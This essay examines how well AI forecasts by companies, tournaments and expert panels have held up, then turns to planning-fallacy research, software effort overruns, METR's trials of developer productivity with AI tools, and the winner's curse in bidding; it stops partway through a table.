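In October 2025 OpenAI had not defined its goal precisely. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the goal as "research intern" capabilities that would significantly speed up human research, but gives no test for whether OpenAI has met it. In March 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defined it in an interview with MIT Technology Review as a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief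 scientist trusts AI with experiments*. The main threshold was public six months before the deadline, so OpenAI did not invent it after seeing the results.

The September definition still specifies a few days but adds that the tasks are "well-defined" and that the system works "under human direction". Neither version states how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI has measured both for agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

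Those tasks take one working day at most, while the definition refers to tasks that take several. A human intern would also need help, so the interventions do not refute OpenAI's claim. But someone who expected an intern to finish most multi-day tasks alone could not use these figures to confirm the claim.

In the announcement, OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure effort and cost, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably not speed up as fast as the figures rise. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the 3.1 days of running time as more than three days of "research output".

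The same problem will arise with OpenAI's goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to "define what that means" instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Outsiders can check the result only if OpenAI publishes its definition well before the deadline, including a required success rate and a limit on human help.

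### Altman on agents in the workforce

Altman had made a looser prediction in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*. He wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies.

The first half of Altman's forecast came true if a coding agent counts as a member of the workforce. Anthropic released Claude Code the next month, and the amount of code its engineers merged per day began to climb during 2025 after four flat years. The second half looks early, even at Altman's own company. OpenAI reports that its median researcher was using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time in the research organisation was shorter than the researchers' total working time. If agents had changed little for a typical OpenAI researcher by the end of 2025, they are unlikely to have transformed a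 typical company. The change came quickly afterwards at OpenAI, so Altman seems to have predicted the right change too early.

### The forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022

Forecasters outside the companies instead underestimated progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would score by June 2022 on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with scoring rules. He reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*. The median forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was about 13%, but the best system reached about 50%. Forecasters also underestimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, though by much less. On a test of recognising deliberately distorted images, progress was slightly slower than they had predicted.

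A larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, followed in 2022. Of its 169 participants, some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in past tournaments. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the groups. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on the four AI tests. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the last row concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

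| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happens, so no single row proves that a group was badly calibrated, but all four together are harder to attribute to chance. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500, though these would be the joint probabilities only if the outcomes were independent. They were not, because the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four. The superforecasters may have made one large mistake about that improvement and repeated it on every question.

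In the same tournament, forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

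The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI, which advanced faster than either group expected, but less accurate on climate technology. The experts may have scored better on AI because they knew the field or because they generally expect technology to advance, and four AI questions are too few to tell which. The two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions overall.

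Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well overall because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, but it would have failed badly on the AI tests. A forecaster with a good general record can therefore still be a poor guide to a fast-changing field.

### Forecasts for 2025

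Forecasters did not always underestimate AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, about the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the responses. The last column below is the forecast minus the actual result, so a negative number means the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Error |
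|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

(RE-Bench sets the performance of the starting code at 0 and that of human experts at 1.)

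These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022, partly because some of the progress had already happened. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the reference figures a few weeks after releasing the survey, so respondents did not all start from the same numbers. To forecast FrontierMath accurately, anyone who knew about o3 had to predict a rise of about 17 points instead of 39.

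The respondents were also unusual. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who gave dates of 2030 or earlier forecast benchmark scores no more accurately than those who gave later dates, so a general expectation of rapid progress does not seem to explain why the respondents did well.

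Even this group greatly underestimated revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI traced a small part of the error to the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

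By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They correctly thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy. But they gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which it also did. Many had doubted that a model would soon give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

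### The LEAP panel and unsolved mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined it in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026.

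Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. AI passed that level a year early and reached 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability. AI reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right.

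Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he often set his estimate halfway between the older trend and the faster new one, but progress stayed on the faster one. He also misjudged how scores rise. Low scores tend to multiply rather than grow by a fixed number of points, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a score of 10% to rise by the same two points will predict 12%, which is too low.

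His figures also show that forecasts depend heavily on who is answering. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath within a year, which was almost exactly right. In August, most of the LEAP panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Question wording may explain part of the gap, but the LEAP panel had several more months of evidence, so its lower forecast can't be explained by a lack of information.

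The largest error was in mathematics. In a survey in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, the median forecast was nearly thirty years for something that took 21 months. That would be a delay ratio of about 0.06, or roughly −4 on the logarithmic scale, where Musk's coast-to-coast drive scores +3.

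Todd did little better on this question, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers, as FrontierMath requires, might be much easier for AI than finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the change. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

The mathematics result should not be included in an average of delay ratios, because its predicted date has not passed. Todd's comparison has a milder version of the same problem. A record test score cannot fall, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low at any point in the year, but it can be proved too high only when the year ends. A count made in October will therefore slightly overstate how many forecasts were too low. This bias cannot explain misses as large as those on FrontierMath, because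 only two months were left.

### Who came closest

Overall, Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public as furthest from the truth. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were almost the only ones who expected too much, and in his judgement only by a little. He suggests that someone who had taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

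This is a delay ratio between 1 and 3. OpenAI's intern prediction is at the lower end, if one accepts the company's definition. Amodei's prediction is at about the upper end if one counts only Anthropic's code, and above the range if one counts everyone's. The rule fits these cases if one counts only Anthropic's code, but there are few of them.

Todd scored the forecasts informally and alone, and he had a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of repeating company hype. His scores also cover only about 18 months, in which AI improved unusually fast. That one acceleration affected nearly every question about test scores, so ten underestimates are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. If progress had slowed in 2025, the cautious panels would look better than the company leaders,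 although no one's forecasting method would have been different.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an especially rapid path to AGI. Its authors presented this path as the single most likely one, though their median dates were somewhat later. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which corresponds to a delay ratio of about 1.1 to 1.4. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company at an annualized $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

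Amodei also assessed his own record in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he might not have predicted the specific direction it took in coding. An error of two years would be impressive in a ten-year forecast, but it is large enough to cover almost any outcome when the prediction is for three to six months. The margin also matters for the bigger claim he made at the Council on Foreign Relations. He was perhaps 70 or 80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would exist in two, three or maybe four years, which means between March 2027 and March 2029.

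Nobody yet has a long record on questions of that size. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacked the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration about AGI. The 2022 tournament helps little, because participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. A company leader whose predictions for the next six months take twice as long as claimed to come true might do better or worse on predictions for the next three years.

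### Capabilities, jobs and growth

Nearly all the forecasts that proved too low were about test scores or revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic growth by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Altman's suggestion that agents would materially change companies' output in 2025 therefore looks early, both for OpenAI and for the economy.

People often confuse the two kinds of forecast. In September 2025 Amodei complained that people thought his prediction about code had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". His complaint was fair, because he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would make programmers more productive as long as some parts of the job still needed them. Anthropic's workforce grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, when Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code.

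A large increase in the share of code written by AI can lead to a smaller gain in engineers' productivity and a still smaller effect on the wider economy. In mid-2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that Claude had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood had guessed in 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader replied that engineers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge, and that a gain below fourfold would be surprising. Counting lines of code cannot settle this disagreement,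 because it is about how valuable the extra code is.

Outside the AI companies, AI's effect also depends on how much people use it. Members of the LEAP panel mostly expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, which is higher but still small. If those tasks took as long as the average task and AI halved that time, workers would save just under 3% of their hours.

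The same holds for revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. That equals only about 0.3% of an American economy of more than $30 trillion, so revenue can beat forecasts for several years before it makes much difference to national growth. Driverless cars and radiology are older cases in which a new ability took longer to change an occupation than people close to the technology had expected. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, advised in 2016 that people stop training radiologists.

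AI researchers expect a long delay between machines being able to do work and being used to do it. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both dates had moved earlier since the previous survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. Given the surprise in mathematics, 2047 may well prove too late. But the researchers' median dates are 69 years apart, so anyone who treats a company's date for a new ability as the date when jobs will disappear is making an assumption that most of the field does not share.

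## How software developers misjudge their own work

Company leaders have made too few dated predictions about AI for anyone to tell why some came true late. Predictions about ordinary work are better documented. Psychologists and software researchers have asked students and programmers how long a task would take, then compared the estimates with the actual times. Some researchers also recorded what people were thinking about while estimating, which helps explain the errors.

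### The planning fallacy

People who estimate their own work usually begin by imagining themselves doing it. Suppose a programmer has to add a login page to a website. She pictures designing the form, connecting it to the database and testing it, then adds up the time she expects each step to take. The total leaves out interruptions, such as an urgent fault in another program, and any work she did not think to list, such as changes that a colleague asks for after reading the code. She may remember that her last three pages were late, but one was delayed by a server failure, one by a client who changed his mind and one by flu. None of these seems likely to happen again, so she ignores them. Some other problem probably will come up, though, and her estimate allows no time for it.

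Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this account in five studies of university students. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students finishing a thesis. Each student predicted when they would submit it, and also gave one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as badly as possible. The 33 who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. Even their worst-case predictions averaged only 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students met them. The other four had still not finished two semesters later, so the averages understate the delay.

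Still, students who expected to take longer than their classmates usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Someone who knew the size of the bias could have made fairly useful forecasts by moving every predicted date later.

The researchers tested whether students were naming dates they hoped to meet rather than dates they expected to meet. They asked 104 other students about tasks they meant to finish within a week, and told some of them that the study was about the accuracy of their predictions. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the participants were 74% sure they would finish their academic projects by the predicted time, but they finished only 37% of the projects by then.

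Another 78 students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, and only 3% were about problems that might arise. Another 7% were about past experiences, nearly all with projects that had gone well. When the researchers asked about an earlier project that had run late, the causes students gave for their own delays were more temporary and more specific than those they gave for a friend's. But the students chose which delays to describe, and may have picked ones that really were unusual.

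If people mispredict when they will finish because they ignore the past, reminding them of it should help. Researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who received no reminder finished an average of 1.3 days later than they had predicted. A second group, who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, finished 1.0 days later than predicted. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and wrote a plausible story of how that would happen. Their average error was 0.1 days.

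This removed the bias on average, but individual predictions were still off by about two days in all three groups. In the third group, some students had become too pessimistic, which balanced those who were still too optimistic. Predictions based only on past experience would also have been inaccurate, because the students remembered typically finishing about one day before a deadline but finished the tutorial several days before it.

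Finally, the researchers asked other students to predict when the people in the group without a reminder would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the people doing the task had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Nearly half the observers mentioned the other person's past record, but only 2% of the people doing the task had mentioned their own. The observers' average was 1.7 days too long, and their individual predictions were no more accurate than those of the people doing the task, so asking an outsider can reverse the direction of the error without making it smaller.

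Students took nearly a week to complete the tutorial, which required only an hour of work, so they must have misjudged when they would get round to it more than how long it would take. Software developers make smaller errors on average. This is to be expected, because they often estimate effort, meaning the hours of work a project needs, and procrastination does not add to those hours.

### How far software projects overrun

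*What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) puts the average overrun at about 30%, so a project planned at 1,000 hours would take about 1,300. It finds little sign of improvement since the 1980s. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen), an earlier review of ten surveys, found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their budget or schedule and that the average overrun was 30–40%.

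These numbers are rough. None of the ten surveys used a random sample of projects, and many relied on managers to report their own overruns, which the managers had a reason to understate.

A better-known and much larger figure comes from the Standish Group, a consultancy, which reported an average cost overrun of 89% in its 1994 Chaos Report. People also cite the overrun as 189%, and Jørgensen and Moløkken note in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that government reports have relied on that number. A project that costs 189% of its estimate has overrun by 89%, so people have probably confused the total cost with the overrun.

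Even the 89% figure is doubtful, because Standish refused to tell Moløkken and Jørgensen how it had selected its projects, calling the details business secrets. Its questionnaire also seemed to have no option for projects that came in under their estimates. Respondents apparently had to enter them as having "less than 20% overrun", which would have raised the average.

Standish's own figure then fell from 189% to 142% in two years, according to the software news site InfoQ. Jim Johnson, the company's founder, attributed the shift to changes in the industry. Jørgensen thinks Standish's figures probably improved over the years because its sample, which at first contained too many troubled projects, became more representative. His explanation fits the other surveys better, since they show no such improvement.

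### Estimates made without a bidding contest

The 30% average overrun combines very different situations. Jørgensen reports that underestimation is most common where companies compete on price. Developers who write software for their own organisation don't show this tendency, and may even overestimate. A client who chooses the cheapest of several bids will often choose one that is too low (the winner's curse), even if the bidders are right on average. Part of the average overrun therefore comes from how clients choose bids, and isn't evidence that developers are optimistic.

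A small experiment had similar results. Gruschke and Jørgensen's *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates* describes how five student programmers were paid to estimate and then complete a series of short tasks. On the twelve tasks that all five completed, four had median errors within 7% of the actual effort, some too high and some too low. The fifth typically overestimated by 31%.

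Developers can underestimate larger projects even without competing bids. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken asked 20 professionals at one company to estimate a project that the company had already completed for a customer. The participants, who did not know the project, worked first alone and then in five teams, each with one person from every role. All 20 gave estimates below the actual figure of about 2,400 hours.

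| Who estimated | Average estimate (hours) | 90% ranges that held 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 665 | 0 of 5 |
| Project managers | 996 | 0 of 5 |
| User interaction designers | 1,204 | 0 of 5 |
| Engagement managers, who deal with customers | 1,487 | 2 of 5 |
| Teams, after discussion | 1,548 | 2 of 5 |

The people who knew most about programming gave the lowest estimates. The developers had listed the project's activities in much more detail than the designers and engagement managers had. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the developers' lists left things out, as tends to happen with an inside view, while the others may have compared the whole project with earlier ones. The login-page programmer also leaves things out, on a smaller scale.

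The experiment covered only one project, which took nearly twice the 1,240 hours the company had originally estimated. Any project that overruns by that much will make other people's estimates look low too, and a second attempt might have gone more smoothly. But the project's leader recalled no exceptional problems. The experiment is a reason not to conclude from the in-house evidence that developers estimate large projects well.

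### Ranges that are too narrow

Developers whose estimates are right on average can still be far too sure of them. Gruschke and Jørgensen report that in earlier studies, when project leaders were 90% sure the effort would fall within a range, it did so only 60–70% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues found an even larger gap in three commercial projects. Developers there gave a minimum and maximum effort for each activity, and the actual effort was supposed to be very unlikely to fall outside that range. It fell inside for only 21%, 44% and 33% of the activities in the three projects. The developers were not optimistic, since the work, if anything, took less than the minimum more often than it took more than the maximum.

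One reason may be that people pay little attention to the confidence level they are asked for. In the same set of studies, the researchers asked 105 computing students for ranges around their estimate for a programming task, telling some to be 50% confident and others 75%, 90% or 99%. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in each of the other three. If 0.8 was right for 50% confidence and outcomes were normally distributed, the 99% ranges should have been about 3.1 times as wide as the estimate. The students probably knew that 99% is more certain than 50%, but each saw only one percentage and seems to have given whatever range felt natural.

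Professionals also have a motive to give narrow ranges. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range would look like a "total lack of competence" and would be useless to a project manager. Someone who reasons like this may give a narrow range while knowing that the work is more uncertain.

Developers rarely find out how accurate their effort ranges are. Jørgensen and colleagues reviewed more than 100 projects at six organisations. About 30% had used ranges for individual activities, but only three projects had recorded the actual effort in a way that allowed a comparison. Quick and regular feedback would plausibly solve the problem.

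Gruschke and Jørgensen studied how well five students and ten professional developers judged the accuracy of their own estimates. The students estimated each task, completed it and compared the result with their estimate before receiving the next one. For each task, they also stated how likely the actual effort was to fall within 10% of their estimate. On the first five tasks, they put this likelihood at 50% on average, but the effort fell within that range 16% of the time. On the last five, they put it at 43%, but the effort fell within the range 8% of the time, so their overconfidence went from 34 percentage points to 35.

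The developers' confidence was much more accurate for a wide range, from half to twice the estimate. It averaged 96% throughout, and the actual effort fell within that range about 90% of the time. They knew roughly how large an error could get, but they greatly overestimated how often their estimates would be nearly right.

The five also differed in ways the average does not show. Three adjusted their confidence by looking at earlier results, such as how often the actual effort had fallen within a range, and showed signs of learning. The two who relied mainly on what felt right showed little improvement. Some students also counted a near miss as a success, which made the feedback look better than it was. Most of the professionals also remained overconfident. Their tasks were larger and they had only five, so they had less to learn from. Feedback seems to help people who have a rule for using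 it, and Jørgensen recommends basing ranges on past errors instead of judgement.

### Known budgets and other anchors

Estimates can also go wrong because people move them towards a number they have already seen, even if it contains no information about the question. Psychologists call this anchoring. In software, Jørgensen writes, the anchor may be the budget, the client's expectations or the time available. Developers who learn that the client expects a low price tend to estimate fewer hours, without noticing it. Calling the work "this small and simple project" when asking for an estimate can also mislead them.

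Researchers have tried many ways to undo the effect and found none that works reliably. The best defence is to keep the number away from the estimator. Replacing the estimator with a formula does not fully solve the problem, because a person still has to judge what inputs to use. Formulas also have no clear record of outperforming experts. Jørgensen compared 15 studies in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*. Five favoured experts, five favoured models and five found no difference.

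Anchoring also affects how much weight an internal estimate deserves. Suppose a chief executive announces that a product will be ready in June, then asks the engineers when they expect to finish. If they answer "July", their estimate isn't independent support for a date close to June, because they knew the announced date and might have said October without it.

### Sixteen developers and their AI tools

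The studies described so far compare developers' estimates with the results, but developers can also misjudge work they have already done. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested both kinds of judgement in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

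The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

The slowdown itself is now dated, because the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Even then, the researchers warned against applying the result to other settings, because these programmers knew their large and complicated projects unusually well. The more lasting finding is that experienced programmers could not tell whether a tool was saving them time, even after using it for many hours.

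This misjudgment is less surprising because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each programmer had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, so it probably gave them some benefit other than speed.

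The developers' optimism may also have caused part of the slowdown, and Becker and colleagues list it among the five factors that probably contributed. The developers were free to ignore the AI on any task, so anyone who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

The programmers were much better at telling long tasks from short ones than at predicting whether AI would speed up their work. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual time on tasks where they could use AI, and 0.59 on the others.

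The developers were too optimistic, and outside experts were even more so. Given a description of the study, 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively. In the thesis and tutorial studies, people were also too optimistic about themselves, but observers were too pessimistic about others. Those student observers could draw on a person's past delays, while the experts had no similar record of AI slowing people down. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks. An outside view based on those experiments would have wrongly predicted a speedup.

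One weakness in the measurement is that the programmers reported their own working times, although the researchers checked some against recordings. The size of the effect is also uncertain because only 16 people took part, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the programmers believed they had seen.

### Why the follow-up could not measure the speedup

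METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), tasks took the original programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial had lost many of the programmers and tasks that AI would have helped most.

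By then, many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to join. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

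For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for two of them and makes no difference to the other eight, so it saves 10 hours out of 100, or 10%. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

A blogger's reanalysis of METR's data supports the idea that the missing tasks were unusual. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers could therefore predict, to some extent, where AI would help. If they held back the tasks with the largest expected gains, they probably held back many of the tasks with the largest real gains.

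Newer tools also made time harder to measure. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent completed a task, and could not easily say how many hours the task had taken. Researchers could not test whether the programmers' confidence in AI was justified, partly because of that confidence. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged each day to estimate how much coding agents helped. He calculated that the agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers, if each line was as useful as before and no wordier (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Still, such a large rise in merged code would be hard to explain if the tools slowed people down, so the 2025 result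 is a poor guide to the tools of 2026.

### What 349 workers reported in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR also asked 349 technical workers how much AI was helping them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording.

People can work much faster without producing much more value, because they take on new work when AI makes it quicker to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, that person has done (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks' worth of work in one week. But if the website was hardly worth having, the value of the week's work has barely changed. A worker could therefore correctly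 report a roughly fourfold speedup and disappoint a manager who expected four times the value.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group it examined. METR offers four possible reasons. Its staff knew about the 2025 trial, which may have led them to give more accurate answers or to overcorrect. They may also do different work from the other respondents, or be less able to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but nobody measured how much AI helped these employees, so their lower answers may not be more accurate.

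METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The typical answers are harder to check. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the first trial was measuring a slowdown. They were mostly different people from the trial's participants and did different work, so their estimate may have been right. They expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their later reports match that forecast.

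### From effort to capability

The trial and survey are most relevant to claims about what AI already does for its users. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that Claude had raised their output about fourfold, which is the same kind of judgement that the 16 programmers had got wrong a year earlier. The staff had much better tools than the programmers, so the gain may well have been real, but their impression is weak evidence of its size.

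An engineer who promises that a system will do something by June is also estimating the remaining work, and the research on planning applies to that estimate. The engineer may forget some of the work, overlook interruptions or lean towards a date the company has already announced. These may be the main sources of error if the engineer already knows how to build the feature.

Overruns of 30% are too small to explain the largest misses in the record. An overrun of that size would have turned the 14 months that Musk allowed for the coast-to-coast drive into about 18, but the drive took 111 months. A programmer planning a login page knows that the listed steps will produce one. But Tesla's engineers could have estimated every planned task correctly and still missed the date, because nobody knew whether those tasks would be enough to make a car drive itself across the country.

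Developers' tendency to forget some of the work also cannot explain why so many forecasts of AI test scores were too low. Underestimating the work leads a developer to expect a new ability too early, but those forecasters expected it too late. They misjudged how much AI would improve from a given amount of work, and a programmer's record of meeting deadlines contains almost no information about that.

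## How selection and incentives push public claims upward

The researchers who studied software developers included estimates from everyone in a group. The public, by contrast, hears AI forecasts from the company that won the contract, the founder who raised the money and the researcher whom a newspaper chose to quote. If optimism helped those speakers get noticed, public forecasts will be too optimistic on average, even if forecasters as a group are unbiased. Incentives can add to the error by changing what people say or believe.

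### The lowest of five estimates

Suppose five companies each estimate how long the same software project would take them, and the client hires the one with the lowest estimate. All five would need the same time, and none of them is biased. Each company's error is measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its estimate to the actual time. These errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 26% below the actual time and 35% above it.

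The winning estimate is too high only if all five are too high, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The client therefore nearly always hires a company that has promised too much. To find the size of the typical error, let z be an error counted in standard deviations. The lowest of the five errors is z when one company's error is z and the other four are larger, so its probability density is

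5 φ(z) [1 − Φ(z)]⁴,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of an error below z. The average of z under this density is −1.16. The winning estimate is therefore 1.16 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35 too low on the logarithmic scale. Since e^0.35 is about 1.42, the project typically overruns by 42%.

This is the winner's curse. It gets worse with more competitors, and also when the work is harder to estimate.

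| Number of estimates | Lowest estimate, in standard deviations below the truth | Typical overrun if the standard deviation is 0.3 | Typical overrun if it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
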